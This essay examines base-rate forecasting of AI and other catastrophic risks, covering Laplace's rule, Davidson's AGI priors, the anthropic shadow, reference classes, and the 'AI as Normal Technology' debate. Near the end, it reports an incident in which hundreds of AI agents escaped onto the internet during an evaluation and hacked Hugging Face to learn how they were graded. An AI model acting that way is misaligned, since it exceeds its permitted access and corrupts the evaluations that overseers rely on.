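| Steam, electricity and computing | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Waves of invention since 1770 | 5 | 14% | 45% |
| The thirteen technologies above | 13 | 7% | 21% |
| The 2005 list | 24 | 4% | 12% |

The same history without a global catastrophe therefore gives a chance of 4 or 20 percent, depending on which list is used. The longer list gives a more precise estimate only if its entries are independent, but the internet, for example, could not exist without computers and electricity.

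Even the lowest figure adds up over a century, because new general-purpose technologies now arrive often. There have been fourteen in about 250 years, or roughly six per century. Laplace's rule extends to several trials. After *n* trials without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 24 technologies without the event, the chance for the next six is 6/31, or 19 percent.

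For nuclear war, each year can count as a trial. The 81 years since 1945 have passed without a nuclear war, so Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent, for the next year, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7 percent. The same extended formula puts the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century at 100/182, or 55 percent. Both annual figures are well above the surveyed experts' estimate of about 0.2 percent a year, partly because the experts were asked only about wars that kill at least 10 million people, and partly because both rules use only the count, with no information about deterrence or treaties. Laplace wrote that someone who understood the seasons should be far surer of the sunrise than his rule implied, and the experts similarly know something about what prevents nuclear war, though less than astronomers know about the sun.

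Both rules also assume that the trials are independent and that the record is a fair sample. The record may be biased because only survivors could have compiled it.

### Forecasting AI from reference classes alone

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to forecast AI from a record of this kind. Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence, meaning software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, would exist by the end of 2036. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who hears each year only how much research has been done and that nobody has yet succeeded.

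After 64 years without success, that person could use Laplace's rule to estimate a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. But the same rule implies that in 1956 the researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance of succeeding within ten. If each month counts as a trial, the ten-year figure becomes 99 percent. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, so a forecast that starts from these odds is still too optimistic after 64 years of failure.

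Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50 percent with a more reasonable chance of success in the first year, called the first-trial probability. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version the chance for the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

1 / (N + n).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. If *N* is 300, the yearly chance starts at 1/300 and falls only to 1/364 after 64 failures. Decades of failure therefore lower the estimated chance much less for a project that everyone expected to take centuries than for one that seemed likely to succeed at once.

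The result then depends on *N*, which Davidson chose using four reference classes. The most informative was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and chose a cautious first-trial probability of 1/300 to allow for failures missing from the list. For developments that transform work and society, Davidson assumed two historical examples, which implied a probability below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about one in 170 a year, had the best data but resembled AI least. Davidson used the last class, transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, to rule out absurd results. There were about ten, so a first-trial probability above 1/100 would have implied that too many of them were about to arrive. Davidson considered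 all four arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with 1/300 in the middle.

Progress may depend more on the amount of research than on the passage of time. So instead of treating only calendar years as trials, Davidson also counted each fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power behind the largest systems, as a trial. Both were growing fast, so these methods gave many more trials before 2036. The table gives the chance of success by 2036.

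| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, which leaves out 44 years of failure. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the central yearly estimate from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. But technology barely changed in most of those years, and when Davidson weighted each year by economic growth, the estimate rose to 2.7 percent.

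Davidson's final estimate averaged these approaches, giving 30 percent of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10 percent to the possibility that nobody would ever succeed. This produced a probability of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036 and 5 to 35 percent by 2100. Davidson acknowledged setting the weights by intuition. Even so, to get much below 5 percent, a person would have to believe that in 1956, before the research had started, success was probably hundreds or thousands of years away. The failure of the first 64 years was not enough to justify so low a figure.

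Davidson's 2021 forecast excluded any evidence about how close AI was to the goal. Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were then so far from it. Since then, the excluded evidence has moved strongly the other way. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider it plausible that AI matching the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks will arrive by 2030. They expect roughly continuous progress, which could become very fast once AI speeds up research. Davidson's formula does not take any of this into account. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a calendar year as the trial, it counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2 percent to 2.6 percent.

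## What can a record of survival not show?

Twenty-four general-purpose technologies have appeared without a global catastrophe. Some writers on extinction think such a record proves very little, because if one of the technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to compile the list. The base rate also depends on which cases a forecaster counts. People may have survived because they worked to prevent catastrophe, and the record may be too short to include the worst events.

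### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title term for the part of history that nobody could observe. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given million years, and inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and inhabitants survive on about 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets that are still inhabited, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who estimated the chance of an eruption from that frequency would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

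The gap widens as the event gets deadlier. Survivors can never find an event in their past that was certain to kill everyone, however common such events are. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied this reasoning to Earth in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* If observers need 4.6 billion years to evolve, they will always find that their planet has lasted that long, even if most places like it are sterilized every thousand years.

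Ćirković and colleagues were thinking mainly of natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and exploding stars, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces on Earth. People also apply the argument to technology, saying that surviving the Cold War proves nothing because only survivors can look back on it.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the 5.5-fold figure but thinks it leaves out half the evidence. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over 22 periods of a million years each and find two eruptions, neither fatal. They want to know whether eruptions occur in half of all periods or in one in eleven.

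- Planets that survive tend to have had unusually few eruptions. Among survivors, two eruptions in 22 periods is what frequent eruptions would produce, and this favors frequent eruptions by about 15 to 1.
- Surviving all 22 periods is much likelier if eruptions are rare. The chance is about 15 percent if they are rare and two in a million if they are frequent, which favors rare eruptions by about 79,000 to 1.

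Together the two pieces of evidence favor rare eruptions by about 5,200 to 1. The inhabitants would get the same odds if they ignored their own survival and treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses. According to Thomas, people who believe in the shadow count the factor of 15 but leave out the factor of 79,000.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She studies Earth's geological record, finds few eruptions, and reasonably concludes that they are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same record. Unlike Jill, he could not have observed a fatal eruption, but that does not change what either of them did observe.

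*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) makes the same point with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either gun. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000, so surviving the first round is evidence about which gun the player has.

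*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) starts from even odds that the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction. Out of 100 worlds of each kind, one dangerous world and 90 safer ones would survive, so survivors should put the odds at 90 to 1 that theirs is the safer kind. The two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree on this. Nuclear war would also probably leave some people alive, so if such wars were common, most historians would be living after one.

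The dispute is not quite over. Crisford found that the shadow reappears if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history, though it is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Thomas acknowledges relying on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the shadow and infers that a sterilizing catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could therefore set it off. That inference depends on the shadow being real, and the case against the shadow looks much stronger.

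If survival does count as evidence, it is strong evidence that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is low. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that humans would be about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the natural extinction rate were one in 100 million a year than if it were seven in 100,000. Nearly all of those years passed before anyone had a technology that could kill millions, so the calculation cannot be extended to new inventions.

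The record is also subject to ordinary survivorship bias. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and watched them all reach 100. Lists of general-purpose technologies partly share this problem. Scholars choose technologies that succeeded, and most of the histories they read come from societies that lasted, since people who died out, such as those on Flinders Island, left no account of what went wrong.

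### One event, many classes

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Nine in ten Englishmen who live there are worse off for it, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit. Smith belongs to both groups, so the two figures give conflicting estimates of whether the move would help him. Philosophers often treated this reference-class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises for all the main accounts of probability, because a probability always depends on which facts about the case one takes as given.

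Smith could look for figures on Englishmen with tuberculosis, a narrower class than Englishmen or people with tuberculosis. Narrowing works until the class contains no past cases, and an event without precedent reaches that point at once. The arrival of advanced AI fits at least four broader classes, and their base rates differ widely.

| Class | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Thousands | Almost never a disaster for a whole society |
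| General-purpose technologies | The eleven discussed earlier | One break, after ocean-going ships reached the Americas |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical, biological, nuclear | Armies used all three to kill thousands; none has destroyed a state |
| Arrivals of a more capable species or society | Neanderthals, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania | The earlier inhabitants died out or lost most of their population every time |

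Which cases belong in each class is also debatable. Researchers still dispute why the Neanderthals disappeared. Japan and Siam (now Thailand) met much stronger Western powers in the nineteenth century and were never colonized. Adding them changes the last row from four disasters in four cases to four in six.

Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued about such choices for two decades. In a mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) claims that no past situation resembles AI closely enough for an outside view. He adds that people who offer analogies tend to pick them after deciding what the result should be.

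In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called the dispute over which past cases to compare AI with "reference class tennis". One participant had grouped the expectation of a sudden leap in AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by that person's count, had come true. Hanson had compared AI with the shifts to farming and industry, and so expected much faster economic growth. Yudkowsky could have answered with the origin of life and the origin of deliberate design, which would make any forecast of continuity look foolish. Whatever happened, someone could say afterward that the right class had been obvious.

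The experiments behind the outside view were about tasks like homework. Students who expected to finish ten days early usually finished one day early, and their next assignment differed from the earlier ones no more than those differed from each other. Yudkowsky thinks the method has proved reliable only in cases like that. A class of eleven general-purpose technologies that includes both farming and the airplane is much more varied. It is so broad that almost any major invention would fit in it, which makes its average a poor guide to any one of them.

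Hanson replied that the distinction between inside and outside views is a matter of degree, and denied trying to end the argument. Every forecast relies on some abstraction, such as "growth phase" or "self-improving intelligence". Hanson suggested asking what each abstraction leaves out and how well it has worked for other people who used it. That seems better than proposing rival reference classes, though it does not guarantee agreement.

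Kokotajlo recommended the outside view in 2019, based on results from forecasting tournaments, but later had second thoughts. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things that people discussing AI called by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. Perhaps only a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. Because the term let people credit other methods with one method's good record, Kokotajlo recommended dropping it and naming the method actually used. A critical reviewer replied that people also misuse the word "truth", and that asking speakers what they meant would be enough. Kokotajlo found this milder advice sensible but stood by the original recommendation.

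Base rates are still useful. A forecaster who makes thousands of predictions, as an insurer does, can check them against outcomes in many overlapping groups and correct the errors. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that large numbers ease the problem in this way, although they do not settle the true probability for any one individual. For a single event, a forecaster can at least show how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class. Someone who is 90 percent confident that general-purpose technologies are the right class (one disaster in eleven) and gives 10 percent to arrivals (four in six) would estimate about a 15 percent chance of disaster, with nearly half of that coming from the class they think is probably wrong.

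### Disasters that people prevented

People worked to prevent some of the disasters that never happened, so the record measures the danger and the response together. If a hazard leads to disaster 30 percent of the time when people ignore it and 3 percent of the time when they respond, a history of people who responded will show 3 percent. The effect of the response varies a great deal from case to case.

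The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, probably made a very large difference. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol in 1987. It at first required countries only to cut the main gases by half, but later amendments phased them out. In 2009 NASA scientists led by Paul Newman simulated a world in which production of these gases had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and people in Washington, D.C., could get sunburned in about five minutes.

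The simulation assumes that nobody would have reacted as the ozone thinned, which is unlikely. In 1978, before the treaty, the United States banned most spray cans that used the gases. Without the treaty, governments would probably have acted after more damage. But the chemistry is well understood, so unchecked production would almost certainly have done great harm.

The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. Governments and firms spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little failed when the date came. Skeptics point out that countries that spent far less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. But those countries often depended less on old custom-built systems, and they ran software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere.

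The faults that remained suggest what the repairs prevented. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and sent more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a child with Down syndrome. If no one had fixed them, thousands of such errors would probably have seriously disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices for weeks or months. Society was never likely to collapse, because most programs would have failed in ways that people could notice and fix.

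The precautions taken with recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, probably prevented very little. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments, in case altered bacteria escaped and spread disease. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on rules requiring stricter laboratory safeguards for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. In one of the experiments that later tested the danger, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found the bacteria much less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The government began relaxing the rules within three years, and no epidemic has come from this kind of work.

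The outcome would probably have been much the same without the Asilomar meeting. The biologists could not have known that in 1975, and the pause gave them time to find out without losing much. Still, counting every safe outcome as a disaster averted exaggerates what precautions achieve.

Defenders of base rates are right that, when making predictions, forecasters have no reason to adjust the record for the effort behind past survival. If societies usually respond to clear warnings, they will probably do so again. But the record does not justify skipping that effort, because people who relax because of the record remove one of the causes of survival.

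Circumstances also helped the effort. Molina and Rowland's warning came eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and a small number of companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. Programmers knew exactly when the year-2000 problem would arrive. Most of the biologists depended on government grants, so a condition on that money was enough to bind them. These successes are weaker evidence about hazards that come without warning or that many competing groups have reasons to keep producing.

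### Rare events that dominate the total

Measuring a thousand adults gives a good idea of the tallest person one is likely to meet, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average, but wars vary far more in size. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among those that killed more than about 7,000 soldiers, the number of wars at or above a given size fell only to about 30 percent each time that size was multiplied by ten. At that rate, of 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 kill at least 100,000, nine at least a million, and two or three at least 10 million. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The two world wars account for more than three-quarters of all the battle deaths in the data.

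The largest event so far is therefore a poor guide to the largest one possible. Someone who studied the same data in 1913 would have found no war with more than about 310,000 battle deaths, the toll of the Paraguayan War of the 1860s. The First World War killed about 8.6 million soldiers, almost 28 times as many. Including the slightly earlier Napoleonic Wars would have given a better warning, but still an insufficient one.

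Long quiet periods are also weak evidence of safety. If wars on the scale of the world wars broke out at random about once a century, the chance of none in 81 years would be about 44 percent. Clauset compared the relative peace since 1945 with what an unchanging process would produce and found that chance could easily explain it. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the data could show that the underlying risk of large wars had changed.

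Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion from two thousand years of conflicts in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They found no trend in the time between the largest wars, and found that the average size of past wars falls well short of the true average, even after capping a war's possible deaths at the world's population.

Suppose some kind of event kills 1,000 people in 99 cases out of 100 and 10 million in the other case. The true average is about 101,000 deaths. But a record of 24 cases, as many as there are technologies on the 2005 list, has a 79 percent chance of containing no large event. Anyone who relied on such a record would estimate the average at 1,000. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on how often an unseen event happens, but it gives no information about how bad the event would be.

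Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård reanalyzed the same 95 wars in 2020, looking at the full range of war sizes as well as the largest wars. They found that the pattern probably did shift around 1950, after which wars tended to be smaller. Both results may be right. The typical war can get smaller while the chance of a rare, enormous one stays too uncertain to measure, and the enormous wars cause most of the deaths.

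Many harms from technology have no such tail. Road accidents killed between 32,000 and 44,000 people in the United States every year from 2010 to 2024. Those deaths come from tens of thousands of separate crashes, and no single crash can kill a million people, so a few years of figures are enough to predict the next year's total fairly well.

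## Does AI belong in the same class as past technologies?

Since 2025, much of the argument over which past cases AI resembles has been about *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published that April with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" in contrast to the view of AI as a coming superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human abilities, which they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. They predict a median outcome without attaching probabilities, and recommend treating AI as a tool that people can and should control.

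### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI research to economic impact into four stages and argue that faster progress in one does not remove the limits on the next. The table draws on the essay and two follow-ups they published in 2025, *AGI is not a milestone* and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
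|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as the language models behind chatbots | The cost of computing, data that comes only from real-world use, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Making a capable system reliable enough for a particular job |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
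| Diffusion | Use spreads through whole industries | Laws, the structure of organizations, and changes that many parties must make together |

One of their examples of the second stage is a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Air traffic control, an example of the last stage, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

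The essay also describes progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that this implies slow progress because putting each advance to use takes messy work across society, which buying more computer chips can't speed up.

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects what AI can do to its effects on society. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape the result. They thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the systems. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their view. When critics asked what the world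 would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025.

They called this a very weak claim, almost a tautology. The causal chain is hard to dispute, but it does not show how long each link takes. The forecast of decades also assumes that the later stages will keep moving at the speed of human learning and human institutions. Critics reject this second claim, which rests on the history of earlier technologies.

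### The case from earlier booms

Hanson makes the historical argument more bluntly in a blog post, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology. In the late 1990s, enthusiasts thought the internet had made the old rules of economics obsolete. Shortly before the crash of 2000, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian published *Information Rules*, which explained much of the new economy with familiar principles. Hanson thinks other economists were basically right to predict that the internet would need decades to have its full effect, as steam and electricity had.

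Hanson counts four cycles since 1900 in which stock prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together. The first three peaked around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end the same way. Hanson worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993 and admits he believed that era's hype. He considers an effect large if it shows up in economic growth or in the share of people who work.

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, knows the same history but expects generative AI to spread faster because it arrives over the internet and takes instructions in ordinary language. Hanson replies that earning money from AI takes far more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. Each is right about a different measure. Chatbots can reach people as quickly as television did, but firms may still need as long to reorganize around them as factories needed for electric motors. *GenAI as Normal Technology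 Adoption* (2026), by the historian Lee Vinsel, describes people's adoption of generative AI as entirely ordinary, but that doesn't settle how soon the economy will change.

Hanson's position is compatible with the 1998 forecast of an economy that doubles every week or two, because that forecast concerned machines that replace most human labor. In the blog post, Hanson still expects such machines eventually, perhaps after an interruption caused by falling population. He denies only that today's AI will have huge effects soon.

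General-purpose technologies have also affected productivity at different speeds. The economist Paul Krugman thinks commentators on AI rely too heavily on the example of electrification. He would give equal weight to the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technology, and to the computer boom of the 1990s, which faded disappointingly early. Someone who accepts that AI belongs with electricity and computers could still expect a forty-year wait for productivity gains, a short burst of growth or a modest result.

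### What earlier technologies could not do

Engineers had to redesign factories to use electric motors, and much of the delay was the time they and the factory owners took. Unlike electric motors, AI may be able to do some of the work of adopting and improving itself. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument central to "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", his 2025 reply to "AI as Normal Technology". He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people.

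Alexander disagreed mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. He also argued that people in cautious professions such as medicine were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to change. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving it.

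Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain in *AGI is not a milestone* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They acknowledge that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if AI still spread slowly. They recommend an early warning system for self-improvement.

Earlier machines mostly extended human judgment, whereas AI may replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can surpass people at many real-world tasks by as much as it does at chess. They think, for example, that trained teams with simple software already forecast elections and other political events almost as accurately as possible. Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that biology does not fix human ability, because people keep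 acquiring better tools, including AI.

Their argument is fairly strong for elections, since chance limits how well anyone can predict them. It is weaker for finding flaws in software or designing a drug, where chance doesn't limit performance in the same way. The reply about tools depends on a person working with an AI system continuing to outperform the system alone. That was true of every earlier tool because none of them could do the job without a person.

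The same assumption underlies their account of work. They point out that people are a "moving target" because tasks lose value as machines take them over, and people move to other tasks, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. The grandchildren of displaced weavers did find better work, but a general AI system, unlike a power loom, might also learn the jobs that people move to.

AI may also act on its own. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings let it do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems and also to order materials and direct experiments. Proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments depend on someone giving the system permission. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have strong commercial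 reasons to keep people in charge, and that regulators can reinforce them. Their argument is most convincing where a company pays for its own mistakes, as the maker of a self-driving car usually does, and less convincing where others bear the harm or a rival gains by removing the human check.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, grants that AI's test scores exaggerate its practical usefulness and that it spreads slowly in fields where errors are dangerous. But it argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Slow spread does not rule out a change that large. Farming, for example, took thousands of years to spread and left almost nothing of the old way of life.

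### Can AI do the reorganizing?

A reader of Hanson's post suggested that AI might one day be smart enough to redesign business processes itself, but thought this was a long way off. Whether it would matter depends on how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting. If a change requires *w* years of work and *r* years of waiting that no one can shorten, and AI makes the work *s* times faster, the change takes

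w/s + r

years. Suppose a hospital system needs six years to write software, redesign jobs and train staff, and four more years for new laws and contracts. If AI speeds up the work tenfold, the change takes 4.6 years instead of 10. No AI, however capable, can bring it below four.

Narayanan and Kapoor think *r* is large. They argue, for example, that a shortage of new findings is not the main problem in science, so making findings easier to produce would help less than people expect. Laws and politics already obstruct simple kinds of growth such as new public infrastructure. If steam power had been enough by itself, they write, the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution. They also point out that some limits are choices, and they do not expect societies to let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, however capable it becomes.

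How long firms take to adopt a technology can depend on how much it saves them. American factory owners kept their steam-era shafts for decades partly because early electric drive saved them little. A technology that cut costs by half would have given them a much stronger reason to scrap a working plant. New firms can also avoid the delay altogether, as the websites that took newspapers' classified advertising did. So if AI could do most of a firm's work, the bottlenecks that slowed past technologies would probably weaken, especially in industries that need few permits and little new equipment.

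AI research has some of the lowest barriers to adopting AI, because the people who build the tools also use them, with no customer or regulator in between. Invention could therefore speed up sharply while hospitals and governments change at their old pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan observed that AI researchers and software engineers had needed to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising.

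Narayanan said in the talk that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. This is a narrower claim than that of the previous September's guide, which expected the thesis to survive self-improvement. Narayanan added that he was not very worried about the prospect, and that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His condition and his claim about jobs are compatible if self-improvement speeds up invention but leaves the other stages slow. Self-improvement may arrive soon, however. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that AI will cross the threshold of self-improvement by 2028.

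### Harm that needs no adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson partly accepts the normal-technology view. In a May 2026 essay, he notes that railroads also created bubbles and monopolies, that engines displaced farm workers, and that coal mining and meatpacking were dangerous until regulation caught up. Growth and employment look ordinary to him so far, but the risks of AI do not. He argues that AI systems, unlike cars, develop abilities that even their makers did not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary rules, including bans on selling some products.

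Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede the central point, that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Their forecast of slow economic change depends on the speed of diffusion, but their view of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares. A reader can therefore accept their argument about the economy without accepting their argument about misuse.

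Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm from any source. When the first worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed fixes faster. Tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone can use them for free, but defenders have gained more from them than attackers because defenders can see more of their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would tighten controls on the steps after someone obtains the information, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

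These precedents apply only partly to AI. A fuzzer finds a fault, but a skilled person usually has to work out how to exploit it. An AI system that can do both removes a step that used to limit the number of attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan also do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and they admit that the earlier ones were painful. For a short time, a 15-year-old could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

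Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments about slow adoption and resilience are also hard to combine. Organizations have to adopt defenses too, so the slowness that delays AI's benefits also delays resilience. Suppose a developer withholds a model that can break into common software, and six months later someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. A software company that repairs its products in two months is ready in time, but a school district that takes two years to replace its old systems is exposed for eighteen months. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the places most at risk, and those are also slow adopters.

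They also acknowledge the political obstacles. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which they say the US government handles badly. By May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They warned that governments would either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into harsher and less effective measures. The argument is sensible as advice but weaker as a forecast that society will cope, because it depends on governments doing what they have so far failed to do.

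Their objection to extraordinary measures also has a historical basis. They call a rule extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Hanson, who considers the danger from self-improving AI small, would address it with extra legal liability.

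Autonomous systems are a harder test of the normal-technology view than attackers are. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during an evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. No customer had adopted them, so the incident fits poorly with the guide's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. A defender could answer that running hundreds of agents in a company's own systems is already a form of deployment, and that better computer security would have contained them. If so, deployment can begin inside the laboratory, before any of the slow stages has started.

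### Are nuclear weapons a better comparison?

People who expect sudden harm from AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2025 proposal called "Superintelligence Strategy", which would deter any state from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. The proposal is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

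Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. An explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, but AGI has more than twenty definitions, and researchers could not agree in 2025 whether OpenAI's o3 already qualified. The bomb also changed war and diplomacy at once, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no immediate effect on the world. AI work is harder to keep secret too, because hundreds of thousands of people do it, mostly in private companies.

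Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 reply adds that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to make. The methods for building AI are widely known, and they think controls can gain a few months at most. Stricter controls would have to cover models that anyone can download, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Governments would also have to extend them to each new digital technology, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years. Dumbacher reaches a similar conclusion about international politics in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) and expects AGI to follow the path of other innovations that do not work by physical force.

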